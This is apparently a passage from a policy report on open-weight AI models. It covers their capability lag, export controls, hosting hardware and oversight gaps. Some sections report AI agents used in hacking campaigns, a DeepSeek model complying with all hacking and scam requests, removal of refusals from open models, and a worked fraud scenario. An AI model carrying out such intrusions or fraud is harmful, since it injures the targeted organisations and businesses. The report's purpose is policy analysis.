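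In a simple model, the length of task that the best closed models can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind. Closed models have doubled their task length *L*/*D* times in those *L* months, so open models can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as long as closed models can.

| Lag of open models | Task length doubles every 4 months | Task length doubles every 5.7 months |
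|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% of the frontier | 61% |
| 7 months | 30% | 43% |

The second doubling time comes from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study of hacking tasks, and covers models released since 2024. The study estimates that GLM-5, Z.ai's earlier model, lags the frontier by the same 5.7 months, so the formula places it at half the frontier's task length. The best closed models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts a little over three hours, which would put GLM-5 at about an hour and a half.

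These percentages can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a fraudster wants an agent to create a fake timber supplier, with a website, invoices and a believable history of emails. A skilled person would need 16 hours to do this. A closed model first becomes able to do it on 1 March, but its provider recognises the requests and refuses them. With a doubling time of 4 months, open models on that day can handle jobs of about 8 hours if they are 4 months behind, or just under 5 hours if they are 7 months behind. They reach 16 hours on 1 July or 1 October, respectively. From then on, the fraudster could use an open model to send fake invoices to the furniture maker from the earlier sections, even though the closed provider still refuses.

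By then the closed models can do jobs of 32 to 54 hours, so the open models are still at 50% or 30% of the frontier. The fraud has become possible even though the ratio has stayed the same, so a lag only delays it. The operators of closed models can hold back each new ability for a few months. AISI describes this as preparation time for defenders, and the furniture maker's bank could use it to tighten its checks on new suppliers. After that, the closed models' progress offers no further protection against the fraud.

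The arithmetic is only illustrative, because the studies measured the lag by matching test scores, not by timing tasks. It also assumes smooth progress. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps.

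*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex up to 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed raised its task length from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress. It isn't clear whether open models gain as much from longer attempts, but if they do, someone with a cheap open model could make up much of the lag by letting it work longer.

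Some harm also doesn't require a frontier model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each cost roughly $1,000.

### The DeepSeek attacks of October 2026

In late October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 19 organisations in the United States. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers were active inside nine organisations and trying out passwords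 against at least 12 others.

The group used ARTEX, an agent program that splits an intrusion into jobs for several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Vapor Panda ran open-weight models locally, although a reader could easily conclude that it did because Ding and Anderson mention these attacks just after explaining that hackers like such models for that reason. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that the group "may have" cut its costs by running models itself, and may also have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models. ARTEX would work either way, since its documentation, as described in iTnews' *ARTEX AI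 hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, suggests that it can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface.

Cost is a weak reason to think the group ran the model itself, and a wish to stay hidden would be a better one. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. AISI estimated $1.19 for 100 million tokens on V4-Pro at DeepSeek's own prices, and at that rate 1.4 billion would cost about $17. The real figure depends on which DeepSeek model the group used and on the mix of tokens, but a group that can attack foreign ministries could afford several times that.

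If Vapor Panda did run its own copy, no model provider could have seen the attack or closed an account, and the case is an example of what is lost when weights are published. If it used DeepSeek's paid service, DeepSeek had the requests on its own servers and could have refused them, as Anthropic or OpenAI could with their own customers. The problem would then be that DeepSeek failed to notice or act, and the open weights would have played no part. A commercial host elsewhere could also have stepped in.

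Either way, the case is evidence against the condition that a refused agent has no substitute. A US company that turned Vapor Panda away could not have stopped it from using DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 finds that Chinese hackers want Western models but have more trouble getting past their safeguards, and choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap and lax. TeamT5 had not recorded an attack with Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for the hackers to run. If TeamT5 is right, the lag of the best open model may understate how far behind attackers' models are.

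Help Net Security also describes a smaller campaign in which the attackers look more likely to have run the model themselves. The security firm Kaspersky found Chinese-speaking attackers using another agent program, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. By this account, the language model ran on the attackers' own server and sent commands to a simple program on the victim's machine. The attackers took over the most powerful accounts on the network within three to four days of installing the agent. If the model's weights were on that server, there was no model provider that could have cut off the attackers' access.

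Closed models are misused too. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with mostly closed AI. A closed provider has records to investigate and can cut the user off, though it does not necessarily catch misuse sooner. In the CrowdStrike case, the victims still had their own defences. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, told Korean reporters that organisations can detect such attacks if they can see what is happening in their systems and monitor them around the clock.

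### What open weights are good for

A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to a provider. It can adapt the model to a particular job, it pays only for the computing, and no provider can change or retire its copy. These advantages mattered in June 2026, when customers of Fable 5 had to accept Anthropic's logging and then lost the model overnight. Neither could have happened to a firm running its own copy of an open model, because no provider controls that copy. For the same reason, nobody could cut off an attacker running one.

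Open weights also help safety researchers, because some research requires access to a model's internals. AISI says this includes part of its own work.

Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model without strict filters is useful here because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding it to exploit it.

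Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated and that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He argues that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face is one of the companies best equipped to run an open model against an intruder, so its success is limited evidence that a hospital could do the same.

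## Control over the decision to publish: China's draft export rules of October 2026

A developer can withhold a model, weaken it or release it, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public. If only a few firms can train strong models, those firms together decide what everyone else will be able to download. This power is narrower than an operator's, because withholding a model keeps new abilities out of circulation but does not control what people do with models already published. For example, a published model that can buy timber can also split the order into four.

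### Who publishes the strongest models

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The table lists the leading developers in mid-July 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines about a dozen tests. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Developer | Country | Model | Standing in mid-July 2026 |
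|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | Fourth among all models, open or closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | First among models with weights already published |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 | Behind GLM-5.2 |
| MiniMax | China | M3 | Behind GLM-5.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Only previewed; Alibaba ranked it second to Fable 5 |

Meta, Google and the French company Mistral also publish weights. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that American releases are voluntary one-offs that developers can't plan around. Developers who want a model of their own therefore tend to start with Qwen or DeepSeek.

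Chinese models also lead in usage on OpenRouter. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled close to 60% of the platform's tokens by August, almost three times their share in January. Their share of the whole market is probably lower.

*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) looks at downloads from Hugging Face instead. American companies once accounted for well over half of them. That share has fallen, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have risen quickly since early 2025. Kaffee and Longpre also found a growing role for hobbyists and small groups who compress, repackage and adapt other people's models. Most of them need a large developer to publish a model first, so the field is less crowded than it looks.

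All five companies in the table answer to one government, which may matter more for control than how few they are.

### What the draft covers

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese firms may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

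The draft rules would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests. "Core technology" includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and the methods for training the model and running it efficiently. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines how each test would work.

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** No released Chinese model is known to have reached this. The largest used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.
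- **At least two trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models qualified by 20 October, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and often build large models that use only a small part of themselves for any one request, so size catches models that a compute test would miss.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The draft counts overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety and training efficiency, and names no ranking body.

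The last test is the broadest. DeepSeek's models have fewer than two trillion parameters, but the company handled more than a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic in June, so its most popular model could probably qualify on use alone. A developer could avoid the size test by keeping a model just below the limit, though that may be hard to sustain. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

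The draft would also restrict exports based on training data, separately from model size. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. A model would be exempt from the important-data rule if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer met several safety conditions, or if the data were lawfully public. The Straits Times describes the size test as applying to models trained on important data, but JT&N and ChinaTalk treat the size and data tests as independent.

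How the model reaches foreign users would matter as much as its size. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson set out the main cases, which the state news agency Xinhua published in 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or website run by the developer | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
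| Weights installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer to install | Licence, on application |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Licence, automatic on filing |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The draft rules are partly backwards for containment. A Chinese developer would have to apply for a licence to give unpublished weights to one foreign cloud company, even though that company could keep logs and close accounts. It would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights to the whole world. The ministry tests whether restricted technology leaves China, not whether anyone can control the model afterwards. The exemption for online services fits containment better, because the developer keeps operating the model.

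The automatic licence may be less automatic in practice. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quoted by Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, said its practical meaning was still unclear. The licence may also not help a model that falls under one of the outright bans. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on AI that writes malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The final text will need to settle whether this covers a general model with strong hacking skills.

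### Registration and the months since July

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, Chinese firms have had to register before selling any of the 40 listed technologies abroad, licensing them for use there or transferring control of them to a foreign owner. Registering does not give them permission to do so. ChinaTalk calls the requirement unprecedented for a draft revision of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. Firms must judge for themselves whether they are covered, and Akin considers the scope unsettled.

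DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese state media commentary by 玉渊谭天. State media has a reason to show the system working smoothly, but the claim is specific, and the companies could contradict it if it were false.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), Global Times defended the draft as a routine revision that leaves most AI technology free to export. In an article posted the same day, JT&N still treated the new entries as proposals and warned companies not to rely on the automatic licences until the final catalogue appears.

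In its October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. CNAS (2026) had earlier cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbs on overseas access, with options going as far as barring public release. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that people had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025 but that releases had continued.

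The draft fits either reading. Under it, Beijing would allow open releases with little scrutiny, but it would also have a list of the strongest models and a licensing system in place, and it could later make the licence harder to get.

China has strong reasons to keep its strongest models open. President Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI on 17 July. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes how Chinese writers present open models as a "digital public good" for poorer countries. A Lawfare commentary compares them to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to Ethiopia, which left the country dependent on a network it could not easily replace. Closing off the strongest models would give up that influence.

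### Withheld and weakened releases

Some developers have already become more careful about publishing weights. In November Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Alibaba had said in July that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but Ding and Anderson do not name the withheld edition, so it may be a different model.

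It is also unclear whether the draft rules caused the change. Withholding the weights would spare Alibaba the licensing question, since foreign customers could still use the model online, but it also has a commercial advantage. When weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and the Manhattan Institute points out that competition between those hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. As the only host, Alibaba keeps that business to itself.

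Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are better evidence that safety concerns affect what developers release. Both companies reduced their models' hacking abilities before release and improved their defensive skills. The changes came soon after Beijing proposed to ban exports of AI for attacking critical systems, and they would be a sensible precaution for a company unsure what the ban would cover. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a more direct reason at an event in Hong Kong. He said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

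Z.ai carried out its security review of GLM-5.3 at least two months before the draft, so one developer took precautions without waiting for these rules. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of how much hacking ability the Tencent and Moonshot models have lost, or of how easily someone could train it back in.

### The American debate

The US Commerce Department could cut off Claude Fable 5 in June because Anthropic still held the weights. It has no similar control over a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. An earlier US rule, from January 2025, controlled exports of some closed models' weights but broadly exempted public ones, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post. The government rescinded that rule in May 2025.

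American proposals have mostly targeted Chinese models rather than open weights in general. Rogin and Frankel reported that Washington was considering limits on American firms' access to Chinese models. In August, the Center for a New American Security published a case for action, citing five CAISI reports on Chinese open models. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

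This difference matters to someone who uses a model as it comes, but less to a determined criminal, who can strip the refusals from an American open model within minutes. A ban on Chinese models in American companies would also mostly bind firms that obey the law, so the furniture maker would have to find another model while the fraudster who sends it fake invoices would keep using the old one.

Industry pushed back quickly. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and others signed an open letter, according to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models increase competition and let customers keep control of their data, but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Within days, nearly 150 companies had signed,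 including OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*.

The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run models than if only a few do. The letter defends distillation, although OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban and has called unrestricted models a public good, but he wants controls on chips, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. The Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already own the computing power, and Anthropic is one of them. Mandatory testing could apply to any developer before release, so it would still come closer than a ban on Chinese models to controlling the decision to publish.

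Others want more American open models. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk checks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions would harm innovation and liberty more than open models harm security.

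No ban had followed by October. The simplest reason, judging by Rogin and Frankel's account, is that most officials agreed that Chinese open models were a threat but disagreed about what to do. The White House's AI Action Plan had said that open models have geostrategic value, and Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted America to compete with Chinese models instead of retreating from open source. Most of the large AI companies also opposed a ban. These are probably the main causes, though no official says so directly in these accounts.

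### Could a few developers hold the line?

Critics can argue that control over publication comes too late. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are already on computers worldwide, and the Chinese draft exempts anything already public. The draft may also speed up publication for a while, since ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final.

A supporter would answer that future abilities matter more. In the previous section's example, open models that were four months behind could do the fraudster's 16-hour job by 1 July. If every developer had stopped publishing on 1 May, open models would have stayed at a little over 11 hours and could not have done the job. But people can get more out of old weights by letting a model work for longer, and a gain like the one GPT-5.3 Codex made that way would take an 11-hour model well past 16 hours. Withholding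 new models would therefore delay such abilities, and the length of the delay would depend on how much more people can get out of the models they already have.

Another objection is that the plan needs rival governments to want the same thing. ChinaTalk divides Beijing's controls into those that protect Chinese intellectual property and those that protect state security. Washington worries about dependence on Chinese technology and wants American models to replace it. Neither government is trying to stop agents from committing fraud in foreign markets. A second Lawfare commentary adds that American chip controls failed to create a lasting lead over China, and that trying to preserve a lead by denying China access to technology may have helped to close it.

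But governments with different motives can still agree on particular controls. Beijing wants to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, and the June order against Anthropic rested on a similar fear of hacking. The two countries had also made progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. They could conceivably agree to hold back the most dangerous hacking abilities, but they are much less likely to agree on controls for the models that ordinary commercial agents use, because each government wants companies abroad to adopt its own country's models.

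Defection is the hardest problem, because withholding a dangerous model works only if every developer does it. If seven developers each independently had a 90% chance of withholding one, the chance that all seven would do so would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. Each withdrawal also makes defection more profitable, because the last company still publishing would attract every customer who wants a model of its own.

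Developers' decisions to publish are not independent, because one Chinese rule could bind Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba on the same day. A developer elsewhere that kept publishing would need the money and computing power to train a model nearly as good. At present, such a rule would leave the world with weaker open models, though perhaps not for long. In March Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and other developers to build open frontier models, and the Manhattan Institute's plan would have American laboratories publish on a schedule. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing, American policymakers who dislike depending on Chinese models would have a new reason to supply replacements.

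## The hardware that open models need: Kimi K3 and a laptop model

Anyone can download a published model, but running it takes a computer with enough memory to hold the weights. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and very few people own a machine that could load them. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released three months earlier, runs on a good laptop. Whether open-weight agents can "run anywhere" depends on the model. An agent that needs Kimi K3 will usually depend on a cloud company or specialist host that can refuse to run it, while an agent that works well enough with Qwen3.6 27B may have no operator.

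### The memory and cost of Kimi K3

To find how many bytes of memory a model's weights take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each one and divide by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up 1.4 terabytes.

Moonshot released the model in a 4-bit format, so there is no larger original for users to shrink. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, the company adapted the model to this format (MXFP4) late in training. The format stores one 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The technology blog Interconnected gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits, which would explain the difference.

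Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 104 billion parameters. This greatly reduces the computation per token but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128, which is too little for the weights. Twelve chips would be just enough for the weights. Two servers hold 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves about 700 for the text the model is working on. Raymond (2026) likewise estimated in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？* that running the model at a useful speed would take 12 to 16 H200s. Newer chips hold about twice as much, and Dell lists a single server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible.

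Raymond put the cost of the H200 equipment at 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly $0.7 million to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $19 to $38 an hour, before electricity and staff. Renting costs more per hour because the cloud company must also cover idle machines and make a profit. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day, which a company or many criminals could afford. An individual could rent the chips for an afternoon, but would need an account with a cloud company.

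Compression reduces these requirements. Volunteers published compressed versions of Kimi K3 soon after its release. At 2 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 700 gigabytes, which fits in one server of eight H200s. But the most expensive MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes of memory, less than 0.4 bits for each of Kimi K3's parameters. The model is unlikely to remain useful if compressed that far.

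### A model that fits on a laptop

The same calculation for a model with 27 billion parameters gives 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. In practice, Qwen3.6 27B takes up about 15 gigabytes, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, takes up about 17 gigabytes.

The release format matters more for this model. Other people made most of its 4-bit copies by compressing the weights after Alibaba published them. Hugging Face lists 634 compressed versions, including one from NVIDIA. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights, the model would need 54 gigabytes, too much for any gaming graphics card. Compressing a model after training usually makes it somewhat less accurate. According to the community article, models of this type lose one to three points on the Artificial Analysis index, on which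 the full version of this model scores 46.

| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 27 billion |
| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| Reported size | 1.56 terabytes | About 15 gigabytes |
| Source of the 4-bit version | Moonshot's own release | Mostly compressed by others after release |
| Machine that can hold it | 12 to 16 H200 chips, or one server with newer chips | A good laptop or one gaming graphics card |
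| Approximate cost of the machine | $0.7 million to $1.3 million | Under $2,500 for the graphics card |

*Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (Migdał, 2026) describes using the model on a MacBook. Migdał had found earlier local models disappointing, and called this the first that made sense to him as a general intelligence. Running it also made the laptop so hot that he photographed it with a thermal camera.

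An agent needs a computer that can process long text quickly as well as hold the model's weights. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the newer model on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The card could hold the model and a very long text, but with one popular program the model took about 30 minutes to begin its answer. The testers suspected a software fault and tried another program. Such delays hurt agents more than chat users, because an agent rereads its instructions, earlier steps and tool results as it works. On recent MacBooks, according to the community article, output slows by 30 to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

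### How far laptop models trail the frontier

The largest open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index in 2026. Open models that fit on one gaming card lag further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

In Epoch AI's data, the lag between closed models and small open ones depends on the test. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters on 29 July 2025, and it scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, the first closed model to score at least as high, came out six months earlier. The same Qwen model scored 71% on a test of difficult science questions, a mark that OpenAI's o1 had passed almost eight months before the Qwen release. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag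 in real work may be longer.

Newer scores suggest a similar lag. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a model with about 26 billion parameters. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*, it scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and a compressed version can run in 13 to 15 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 page lists scores on the same test for larger models.

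| Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open, needs servers) | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 67.0% |
| Inkling 2 Mini (open, fits on a laptop) | 48.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 46.2% |

GPT-5.5 came out in April, so closed models had passed Inkling 2 Mini's score at least six months before its release. But Inkling 2 Mini did slightly better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in early July. These comparisons are rough because the companies ran the models with different agent programs and developers reported several of the scores for their own models. The 48.2% score is for the full model, so the version that fits in 13 gigabytes may do worse.

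Small models are improving quickly. The best open model that could run on a top MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, and the improvement came almost entirely from better models and compression. The community article overstates this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, since a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The score of 47 also can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's 57.1 in Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, because the Kimi K3 score is from a later version of the index.

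In late November, the company PrismML released a version of Qwen3.8 27B that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or about 1.7 bits per parameter, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). On 4 December, Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) reported another small model from Alibaba, whose weights would take up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

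### What an agent on a laptop can do

An agent needs a model that can call tools reliably, and small models now do this well. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook with 36 gigabytes of memory. All three passed at least 13 of 14 tool-calling checks. Precise work went less well. The smallest model answered 7 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions correctly, or 9 when it wrote notes to itself before answering. It passed three of six multi-step agent tests, or five with the notes. Lasn didn't run the two larger models on the agent tests because his laptop was short of memory.

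These are small tests by one person, but many harmful agents also do simple work. Splitting the furniture maker's timber order to stay under the approval limit takes one division and four tool calls, which a laptop model could manage today.

The fraudster who wants to invent a timber supplier has a harder job, and here the hardware does make a difference. In the earlier example, open models that trailed by four months could do this job on 1 July. If laptop models trail by 6 to 12 months, they would become able to do it between 1 September and the following 1 March. For two to eight months after 1 July, the fraudster would have to use a hosted open model, rent computers or buy expensive ones, and a host or cloud company might notice and refuse. As before, the dates are only illustrative.

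### Clouds and specialist hosts

Large open models therefore still need operators to run them. In *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Digital Trends predicted that cloud providers and larger companies would be the first to offer Kimi K3 at scale.

Price also favors using a hosted provider. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026). At that rate, renting 16 chips for an hour at the assumed price costs as much as 16 million input tokens, not counting output charges. The furniture maker would never use that many. Running a private copy of Kimi K3 makes sense for a firm with a great deal of work for the model, or for someone who strongly wants to keep requests private.

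With seven hosts on OpenRouter on the first day, a customer refused by one could try six others, and there are more hosts elsewhere. The hosts also compete on nearly identical terms, so one that checks its customers more strictly risks losing them to one that doesn't.

Moonshot kept some influence over these companies through its licence. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if its group's revenue has exceeded $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects it to cover almost every cloud platform, from Amazon down to small specialists. Moonshot could in principle use these agreements to set rules on customer checks and misuse for most commercial hosts.

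The agreements seem to serve a commercial purpose instead. Databricks, an American data company, bans customers who use Kimi models from using them to build competing models and from removing Moonshot's notices. These terms protect Moonshot's business but do little to stop fraud. The licence also gives Moonshot less control than Anthropic has over Fable 5. If a host broke it, Moonshot could sue, but the host's copy would keep working in the meantime. A criminal group with its own servers would ignore the licence.

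Chips are another possible point of control, since restricting their sale limits the number of potential hosts. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, suggests that running Kimi K3 no longer depends on Nvidia's products, because Moonshot's tests also used another maker's chips, but the evidence for this is weak. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a test in which several models rewrote small pieces of code to run faster on both kinds of chip. The test shows that Kimi K3 can write code for the other maker's chips, but not that a host could run the model for customers on them.

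It is much harder to say what share of open-weight use passes through hosts. OpenRouter counts the tokens that hosts process, but nobody collects usage data from private copies. Download figures show only that interest in private copies is large. Nvidia's compressed 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B had 1.57 million downloads in a month, although none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered it. One user may download a model many times, and some copies surely run on rented computers, but most people who download this version presumably mean to run it themselves.

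### Checking the customers of cloud companies

A user who rents bare computers and installs an open model avoids the model host but still deals with a cloud company. Under the 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues, cloud companies would report signs of dangerous projects to the authorities, much as banks report suspicious payments.

But the scheme would not detect someone running Kimi K3. Renting 16 chips for a year at the assumed price costs about $420,000, less than a twentieth of the cost of the smallest workloads the scheme was designed for.

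A government could set the threshold lower and require clouds to check anyone who rents, say, 12 or more H200s at once. A customer could not easily get around this by renting six chips from each of two companies, because the chips have to exchange data for every token and a slow connection between them would make the model run very slowly. But Kimi K3 compressed to 2 bits needs only about six chips, and the government would have to lower the threshold further each time compression improved. At some point the rule would cover ordinary companies doing ordinary work, and the checks would cost far more per dangerous customer caught.

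Governments have done little to put the proposal into practice. In January 2024, shortly before the paper appeared, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before Commerce had finished the rule. The remote access bill that the House passed in January 2026 is closer to an export control, because it deals with which foreigners may use controlled technology remotely. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to watch for dangerous uses by any customer.

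For an agent on a rented server, the cloud company's power to end the contract may be the best remaining control, but it works only after somebody complains or the company notices something odd. In billing data, the fraudster's fake timber supplier would look like any other business using 16 chips for a day.

### Servers that nobody supervises

Some owners leave their model servers open to anyone on the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running open models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys counted the Ollama servers that were exposed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the other leading countries included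 the United States, Germany, France and South Korea.

The total overstates how many servers are available at any time, because the researchers saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, and around 5,000 of the most capable were online 87% of the time on average. Anyone who found one of these could use it without an account, at the owner's expense.

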